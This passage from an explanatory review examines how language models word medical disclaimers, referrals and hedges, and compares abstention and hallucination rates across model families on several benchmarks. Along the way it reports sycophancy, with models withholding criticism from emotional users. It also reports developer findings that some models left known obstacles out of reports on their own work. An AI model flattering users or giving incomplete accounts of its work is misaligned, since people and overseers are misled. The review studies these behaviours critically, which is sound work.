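|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
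| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues estimate a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year, but their trend line has only four points, and the mix of developers changes from one to the next. The 2022 figure describes a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a disclaimer in 57.2 percent of its answers. If the average gives each model equal weight, the other eight models from that year averaged only about 1.3 percent:

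(9 × 7.5 − 57.2) / 8 ≈ 1.3

The comparison among OpenAI's models is cleaner and shows the same decline, from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 percent for GPT-4, 14.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the older models may have differed from the versions first released.

The results for images are less uniform. The table shows the four models from 2025.

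| Model | Questions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The paper reports that disclaimers on images fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. But the image figures in its table average 10.4 percent, so the 1.05 may have a misplaced decimal point. If the higher figure is correct, the rate fell by about half, and Google's model accounts for nearly all the remaining disclaimers.

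Disclaimers also varied by type of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 81 percent of its answers on mental health, 27 percent on symptoms and treatment, 14 percent on emergencies, 10 percent on test results and 0.3 percent on drug safety. Gemini 1.5 Flash included them in 99 percent of its answers on test results and 93 percent of those on mental health. None of the three models from 2023 used any on test results or drug safety. These rates don't match the danger to the patient, since a mistake about an emergency or a drug interaction can be fatal.

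### Advice to see a doctor

Referrals are far more common than disclaimers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) used 227 real queries from people seeking advice about undiagnosed symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. Four models answered all 227 in July 2025, with no instruction beyond "You are a helpful assistant".

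GPT-4o then rated the 908 answers on a five-step scale:

1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. advice to see a professional if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a professional
5. advice to get medical help urgently

In total, 97 percent of answers reached at least the third step. The next table shows how many reached the top two.

| Model | Steps 4 and 5 | Step 5 only |
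|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 38% |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 22% |

Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the test by Sharma and colleagues, but it told nearly nine in ten patients in the second study to see a professional. The first result alone might suggest that Grok 3 gave medical advice with no safeguards. The questions also differed, and "see a doctor" is a more natural reply to a patient with unexplained symptoms than to a general question about a vaccine or a drug.

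The scale can't give a comparable disclaimer rate because it records only the highest step an answer reaches. "I am not a doctor, but you should see one" is recorded only as a referral. Reis suggests that different definitions may also explain why an earlier study found disclaimers in only 11 to 13 percent of ChatGPT's answers about hepatitis B.

All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent queries. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries lacked a clear instruction to see a professional, and only 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency queries recommended urgent help. But the answers did not always indicate how soon the patient should go. GPT-4o gave 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency queries, so at least 19 of its 40 answers to high-urgency queries did not mention urgency.

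GPT-4o rated the answers behind these counts, including its own. Its agreement with two doctors ranged from 0.42 to 0.71 on weighted Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 between the doctors. This agreement is high enough to support the overall pattern, but small differences between models could come from the way GPT-4o rates answers.

Chatbots also make referrals when answering questions about prevention. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that chatbots often ended their answers by directing users to a healthcare provider or public health body.

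### Whether fewer disclaimers mean fewer hedges

A disclaimer rate doesn't measure how a model words its claims. For example, a user who describes a painful rash might get any of these three invented answers.

| Answer | Disclaimer | Referral | Hedged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm an AI, not a doctor. This is shingles, and antiviral tablets will clear it." | yes | no | 0 of 2 |
| "This is shingles, and antiviral tablets will clear it. See your doctor." | no | yes | 0 of 2 |
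| "This is probably shingles, and antiviral tablets may shorten it." | no | no | 2 of 2 |

Training a model to write the third answer instead of the first would lower its disclaimer rate but make it hedge more. Hedging may therefore have increased, decreased or stayed the same while the disclaimer rate fell from 26 to 1 percent. Sharma and colleagues did not count hedges but recommend that future studies examine them.

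A widely reported audit in *BMJ Open* doesn't seem to fill this gap. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the chatbots answered with confidence and certainty, and with "few caveats or disclaimers". But the measures it describes cover accuracy, completeness, false balance, references and readability. Hedrih (2026) lists the study's aims in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, and they don't include caveats or certainty either, so the remark about tone looks like a general impression rather than a measurement.

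The only related figure is a count of two refusals in 250 answers, both from Meta AI, which Cha describes in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, a Washington Post report. The chatbot declined to give information about illegal steroid use, and it suggested that someone asking about alternatives to chemotherapy consult a medical professional. Neither refusal was an admission that the chatbot didn't know the answer. Tiller told Cha that such admissions were "unbelievably infrequent", which may well be true, but the refusal count doesn't measure them. The researchers had also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and the version of ChatGPT they used dated from 2022.

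Another study, *Evaluation of the performance of large language models*, scored chatbots' answers about multiple sclerosis on seven criteria, including "indication of uncertainty". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok met this criterion fully, and Copilot met it partially. But each chatbot received only a single verdict, so a general warning at the end of an answer could receive the same "yes" as a hedge on the one doubtful claim.

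Medical answers can also overstate certainty without any marker, by naming one diagnosis when several are possible. Cha describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that gave 21 models 29 clinical cases, starting with little information. The models tended to settle on a conclusion too early and were wrong 80 percent of the time, but they did well once they had fuller information. Counting hedges would not reveal this problem, because a list of four possible illnesses conveys doubt even without a "maybe".

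### Severe conditions and anxious patients

Patients often want to know what it means when a side effect is described as "rare" or "common". Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots to interpret ten such words. They varied whether the condition was mild or severe and whether the patient sounded anxious, then counted the answers that gave no number.

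The table's figures for mild conditions and calm patients are calculated from the paper's overall rates, assuming that half of each model's 800 prompts belonged to each group.

| Answers without a number | Mild | Severe | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 91% | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 2 | 66% | 87% | 61% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 39% | 19% | 43% |

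All four models gave numbers less often when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious, although the differences for Gemini were small. Anxious wording also made the answers 69 percent longer.

A chatbot that explains "rare" in other words has still answered the question, although Jackson and colleagues call such answers abstentions. The result shows that models become vaguer as the stakes rise, but not that they express more doubt, since a vague explanation can still be worded confidently.

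When the researchers required a number, the models' answers varied widely. For a calm question about a mild condition, Claude gave 16.5 percent for "common" and Gemini gave 65.5 percent, while European guidance on side effects uses the word for 1 to 10 percent. Anxious wording or a severe condition changed the number significantly in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word.

### One forecast in six settings

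Researchers can only show whether models treat medicine differently from other subjects by applying the same measure to several subjects. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) did this with nine models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, writing prompts for six settings. Floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions to a drug had high stakes, gambling had medium stakes, and restaurant recommendations and trips to see the northern lights had low stakes.

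In each setting, the model received 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. It had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers drew the estimates from 100 different Beta distributions and repeated each test ten times at ten temperatures.

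Their calibration score rewards a model for giving stronger phrases to larger numbers:

score = J × log(g) / log(7)

They calculate J by comparing pairs of forecasts that received different phrases and finding the share in which the larger number got the stronger phrase, with equal numbers counting as half. The variable g is the number of different phrases the model used. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Likelihood | Certainty of the prediction |
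|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on likelihood, and its phrases were close to the probabilities that experts assign to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. All nine models scored below 0.5 on certainty, but the formula exaggerates how badly they did. Choosing randomly among all seven phrases would put about half the pairs in the right order and score 0.5, while a model that used only two phrases and always ordered them correctly would score 0.36.

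The models may also have had good reason to use few phrases. Even in the most scattered sets, the standard deviation of the estimates was only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would hardly ever have been suitable. When the researchers compared the phrases with the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

The setting affected most models' scores, but no setting was consistently better or worse, and grouping settings by stakes revealed no pattern. Models could still be more cautious about cancer, because choosing a phrase one step weaker for every cancer forecast would keep the forecasts in the same order and leave J unchanged. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that models may use more cautious language for medicine and floods than for entertainment, but their scores can't confirm this.

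GPT-5.4's results are better evidence, because it used one likelihood phrase for each level of probability and the setting barely affected its scores. Given a clear forecast and a fixed list of phrases, it seems to have described the risk of cancer much as it described the chance of seeing the northern lights. A patient's open question comes with no such forecast, so the model also has to estimate how likely the illness is.

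### Legal questions and everyday advice

None of those six settings involves the law. Gani and colleagues included LegalBench in their study of reasoning traces, but they did not score the final answers. In one example about a court opinion, QwQ-32B expressed a doubt in its trace and left it out of its answer. That answer was correct, and a single example can't show how often models are confidently wrong about the law.

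The evidence on everyday advice is also limited. Won and Hu's study of personal advice compared languages and had no medical or legal questions, so its results can't show whether a model uses "perhaps" more often about a quarrel with a friend than about a contract.

### Contested opinions and emotional users

When a user shares an opinion, a model's reply can vary in how openly it disagrees as well as in how sure it sounds. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions and 200 from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, respond to each post twice, presenting it first as the work of an anonymous third person and then as a message from the user.

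In some versions of the message, the user also reported having recently felt angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. A program counted hedges and boosters per sentence in the replies, using a hedge list based on Hyland's work. It counted "think", "feel" and "believe" only when the model used them to state its own view.

The models hedged more and used fewer boosters when they disagreed with the user, fully or partly, than when they agreed. A model could therefore sound surer of its agreement than of its criticism. This difference may not reflect the strength of its reasons, just as a person who tells a friend "I think that might be unfair" may have no doubt that it is.

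Emotional context increased both hedges and boosters. Hedges became significantly more common in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and emotion, and boosters in 42. Subtracting hedges from boosters could have hidden both increases.

The increase in boosters probably doesn't mean that the models became more certain. Part of the booster list comes from VADER, a tool for measuring sentiment in social media posts, where intensifying words may strengthen a feeling. "That sounds incredibly hard" expresses sympathy, but a program could easily count "incredibly" as a booster. Replies that took no side on the opinion had the strongest emotional language and were among those with the most boosters, which fits this explanation. However, the paper's summary lists these neutral replies among those with fewer boosters, which contradicts its results.

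Models often left out their criticism altogether, so hedges were only part of the change. On the forum about behaviour, the share of critical judgments that models dropped when addressing the user directly ranged from 27.7 percent for Claude to 46.3 percent for Llama. The prompts may explain part of this drop, because the first version asked for an opinion on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post and so gave the model less reason to judge.

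That difference in prompts can't explain the effect of emotion, because the emotional and neutral versions used the same post in the same way. Adding that the user felt lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. On the opinion posts, GPT-4o moved from disagreeing to taking no side 63 percentage points more often when told that the user was angry. That figure is based on only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o had rarely disagreed before.

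Some replies replaced the user's argument with a safer point. When one user complained of hypocrisy between political groups, models replied that online discussions can become heated. That is probably true and could be stated without a hedge, but it avoids the user's claim. A measure of tone would then rate the reply as confident, even though it takes almost no position.

### Difficulty, stakes and developers' choices

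Hedges, referrals and disclaimers seem to vary for different reasons. The best evidence on hedging of single claims concerns the difficulty of the question. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged their wrong answers more often than their right ones, so hedging does increase with difficulty to some extent. But most of the wrong answers had no hedge. All the questions were factual, so the result can't show whether a medical or legal topic affects hedging beyond the effect of difficulty.

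Referrals depend much more clearly on the stakes, since all four models in the study by Reis gave stronger advice for more urgent symptoms. Models also included disclaimers more often when interpreting higher-risk medical images. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34 percent of all mammograms, but for 52 percent of those in the category most suggestive of cancer. Sharma and colleagues found a significant difference between high-risk and low-risk images across all the models that could process them.

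But models also differed widely on the same images, which risk can't explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to more than two thirds of its answers about chest X-rays, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none. Versions of GPT-4o differed too. For mammograms, the rate fell from 11.7 percent in the May 2024 version to 1.7 percent in the August version and zero in the November version. The images and the question were the same, so OpenAI must have changed the model in a way that reduced disclaimers, whether or not it meant to.

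More accurate models may use fewer disclaimers because they have less reason for caution. Across the models, higher diagnostic accuracy went with fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models tended to be more accurate and to use fewer disclaimers, so the correlation may only reflect the models' age. A disclaimer that the model is not a doctor also remains true however well the model reads X-rays. Maczan found that a chat template can raise the disclaimer rate without any change to the model, which suggests that disclaimers also depend heavily on how developers set up an assistant.

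Developers' public statements give only a rough idea of their policies. Cha reports that Anthropic trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions, and that OpenAI has worked with more than 250 doctors on improvements that include better recognition of uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet included disclaimers in only 1.8 percent of its answers to medical questions. However, that model is older than the statement, and a referral could also count as acknowledging limits.

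In the test by Jackson and colleagues, a severe condition raised the share of answers without a number by 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same prompts was 63 points, larger than the effect of stakes on any model.

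## How confidence style differs across model families and versions

Model families can differ in how often they abstain and in how they word the answers they give. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can state everything else plainly and rarely mislead anyone. Another can answer every question but hedge its guesses. Most published comparisons of current models measure abstention, but few measure wording.

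### Similar accuracy, a third of the errors

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their argument about grading with the SimpleQA results of two OpenAI models. The table shows these results per 100 questions, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% |
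| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many errors. The effect of abstaining is clearer when accuracy is equal. If two models each get 24 of 100 questions right, but one abstains on 50 and the other on only one, the first gets 26 wrong and the second gets 75 wrong.

Abstaining is only useful if the model picks the right questions. If o4-mini had abstained on 52 questions at random, it would have kept only about 12 of its 24 right answers. The newer model still got 22 right, so it probably abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, though it may also have known more.

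The figures don't show how either model worded its answers. OpenAI counts a response as an abstention only when it gives no specific answer, so some of o4-mini's 75 wrong answers may have been hedged.

Reasoning doesn't explain the difference. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise when it doesn't know something. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, answered almost every question.

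### How the Omniscience test scores abstention

The most up-to-date comparison across developers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of language models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The test has two main measures besides accuracy. Per 100 questions, they are

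net score = right − wrong

hallucination rate = wrong / (100 − right)

A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones has a net score of 0. Based on their SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a net score of −4 and a hallucination rate of 33 percent, while o4-mini would have a net score of −51 and a hallucination rate of 99 percent.

A hallucination rate of 88 percent means that, of the questions a model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 88 percent and abstained or gave a partly right answer to the rest. It doesn't mean that 88 percent of all the model's answers are false.

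The rate alone is also a poor way to rank models, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0 percent. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that was far from the top in both accuracy and net score. Some low values may be data errors. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 0 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had led the test when it launched, with a net score of 4.8. With no wrong answers, that score would mean the model answered only about 5 percent of the questions correctly, which is hard to believe of the leader.

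### Successive models on the same questions

Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate determine the third. The next table shows the results of this calculation for six models on the original version of the test, using their highest or second-highest reasoning settings where the test offered several. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
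|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54 | 41 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March and April 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at most 65 | at most 21 | at least 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 |

The two Gemini models are the cleanest comparison. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and attributes its lead mainly to accuracy. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an 88 percent hallucination rate for the same model. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* puts the rate at 91 percent for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so the tendency to guess wasn't limited to one model size.

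By April 2026, Artificial Analysis had given Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but it made about half as many errors. Google therefore seems to have changed how readily the model answers without making it much more knowledgeable. A difference of one or two points in accuracy means little, since Gemini 3 Pro's own accuracy score moved from 54 to 56 percent between its launch and March.

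OpenAI's models also made fewer errors, but they gained knowledge at the same time. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model but a hallucination rate of 86 percent, which BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) contrasts with 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 in September. Its accuracy isn't listed among the top three, the lowest of which was 65 percent, so it gave at most 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 37 for GPT-5.5.

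The two Claude models belong to different product lines and are not successive versions of one model. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 73 percent, twice that of Opus 4.7, although it made only about four more errors per 100 questions and got about 21 more right. The rate is high largely because it is the share of errors among questions the model didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of those questions.

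### The leaders in November 2026

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* therefore can't be compared directly with those in the table above. The next table shows the three models with the highest net scores at the start of November.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
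|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66 | at most 18 | at least 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

This nearly reverses the order of a year earlier. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well by avoiding wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied more on accuracy. Google's model then took the lead through higher accuracy and frequent guessing. Now a Google model leads by abstaining, and an Anthropic model has the highest accuracy. Calling one family cautious can therefore become outdated within a few releases.

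The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions right than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong. The test subtracts a full point for each wrong answer, which puts Carbon eight points ahead. If it subtracted only half a point, the two would be almost level.

Press coverage has confused the measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate, at 4 percent against Carbon's 11. Carbon's score of 54 is well below 100 mostly because the model abstained, or answered only in part, on more than a third of a deliberately hard set of questions. It gave a wrong answer to only about one in twenty, but the article takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

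The clearest figures for xAI and open-weight developers are from April 2026, on the original questions. Artificial Analysis then listed Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was at 25 percent. This was a change for xAI, whose Grok 4 had led the test on accuracy until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. Neither rate measures how many questions the model could answer.

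These rankings are already becoming outdated. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among the models released that month.

### Words and percentages in different families

None of these figures shows whether a model hedges. The broadest comparison of wording across developers is still the 2025 study by Tao and colleagues, which found that most models' default wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They also asked models to give their confidence as a number, and here the model families differed. The table gives the AUROC for these numbers on SimpleQA (0.5 is no better than chance).

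| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

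For all five OpenAI models, a percentage confidence rating was at least as good a guide to whether an answer was correct as hedging. Hedging was the better guide for both Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance. GPT-5 could partly rank its answers by how doubtful they were when asked for a number, so its poor hedging result doesn't show that it was unable to distinguish them.

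Model size doesn't predict the result in any simple way. GPT-5 scored worse than its two smaller versions with every kind of prompt. This may be partly because the smaller models abstained more, which this measure can reward.

The ranking also changes with the questions. Under the plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.47 on SimpleQA but 0.68 on PopQA, where it overtook GPT-5-mini.

### Hedging in newer versions

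The evidence on newer commercial models is thinner, since *Wrong with Confidence* covers only open-weight models.

*Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions* compares several commercial models with Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5 points lower than Opus 4.6 for directness because it opened with context and caveats, while Opus 4.6 opened with the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such gap. GPT-5.5 scored 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.6 for hedging, but this is below the site's threshold for a significant difference.

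*Sophistication disinhibition relationship in language models* describes a similar change over time. Three language models judged outputs from different model versions, and newer versions tended to score lower on formality and hedging. This began as a visual impression from charts, so it is more a reason to run a proper test than a finding.

If both trends are real, newer models abstain more than older ones but hedge less when they answer. That could help users if the models abstain on questions they would otherwise get wrong, but less hedging would also make the remaining errors harder to notice. To check whether both trends hold, researchers would have to record abstentions and hedges in the same set of responses, which none of these comparisons does.

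Models also differ in how firmly they stick to an answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 26B each abandoned about 23 percent of their correct answers after reading an argument for a wrong option, while Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97 percent. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the rate fell from 64 percent for the smallest model to 18 percent for the largest. The arguments persuaded models more often when the prompt attributed them to the model itself, which raised GPT-5.1's rate by seven percentage points but Gemma's by only one.

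Those results describe how the models behave when challenged, which their first answers may not reveal. The study doesn't report hedge density for each model, so it can't show whether Llama's answers sounded less sure than GPT-5.1's.

AA-PersonalityBench, which Artificial Analysis lists among its tests, may provide a more direct comparison. It scores 30 personality traits, which it combines into eight indexes, and measures 21 characteristics of how models communicate. An index that mixed hedging with politeness or formality would be hard to interpret.

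### What developers report about their own models

Developers also test their models' factual honesty and publish some of the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. These results are the developers' own claims, based on tests they chose.

OpenAI's card for two models from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on hallucinations and a test in which the model's search tool is broken. This is a good test of honesty because the model has to either report that it found nothing or invent a result. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's performance on factuality as state of the art.

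In the card for the next generation, however, OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A report that omits a failed step can give a false impression of success even if every statement in it is true and plainly worded. Counting hedges or testing models on trivia questions would not detect this.

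According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a different kind of overconfidence. In an exercise with teams of biologists, the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. Such judgements have no answer key, so Anthropic had to rely on expert graders.

Google reports an improvement on a test of "unsupported claims" for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. This is consistent with Carbon's low error rate on the Omniscience test, which Google didn't run. But the three companies measure different things, so their cards can't show which model is the most honest.

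### OpenAI's written rule on uncertainty

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, OpenAI would rather a model express uncertainty or ask for clarification than confidently give information that may be wrong. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy and in practice.

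A model can comply with the rule by abstaining, asking what the user means or hedging its answer. A fair test would therefore count only wrong answers given without any of these. The Omniscience figures include all wrong answers, hedged or not, so they can't prove that a model broke the rule.

Still, the available results make full compliance unlikely. GPT-5.5 gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and abstained or answered in part on only about six. To comply, it would have to hedge most of those wrong answers but not the right ones. GPT-5's wording hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, even when Tao and colleagues told it to hedge.

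GPT-6 Astra's lower error count is a change in the direction the Spec describes, but the Spec may not have caused it. A developer might also train a model to abstain in order to score better on tests that penalize wrong answers.

### Why a clean ranking is difficult

A model's name doesn't fully identify what a researcher tested. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o used more bold text and emojis than the version OpenAI supplied to developers. Hedging could differ in the same way. Most people use a consumer product, which adds a system prompt, but most studies test the developer version without that prompt.

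Search tools also affect when a model abstains. OpenAI ran its first SimpleQA tests without browsing, so a model had to rely on what it had learned in training. With a search tool, the same model might find the answer and name its source, using an evidential where it would otherwise have abstained. It might also repeat an error from a web page more confidently than it would have stated its own guess.

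Confidence style also varies with reasoning effort, the amount of text a model can write before it answers. Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5's wording became a substantially better guide to its accuracy when they raised its effort from the minimum to the default, which added about 1,000 tokens per question. More effort doesn't always help, though. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on the original Omniscience questions at its "high" setting (44) as at "xhigh" (43).

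Researchers can't always hold these settings constant. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched reasoning off in all seven of their models to make the comparison fair. That would be impossible with Claude Fable 5.2, which, according to TecAdmin, always reasons before answering. Anthropic also advises developers to leave out the temperature setting, which many studies of intrinsic confidence use.

Some scores may mix two models. The Omniscience tables label several Claude entries with a "fallback", and one entry lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. If the older model answered questions that the newer model's safeguards blocked, the score would partly reflect the older model's behavior.

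A developer can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, and replaced it on October 29 with a version meant to be briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the newer version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna.

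After the update, GPT-6 Luna's answers to a set of health questions were about 12 percent shorter, down from an average of 3,361 characters to 2,970. The change in length alone could have changed the number of hedges per answer. OpenAI announced this update, but a study that identifies its model only as "GPT-6 Luna in October 2026" could be describing either version.
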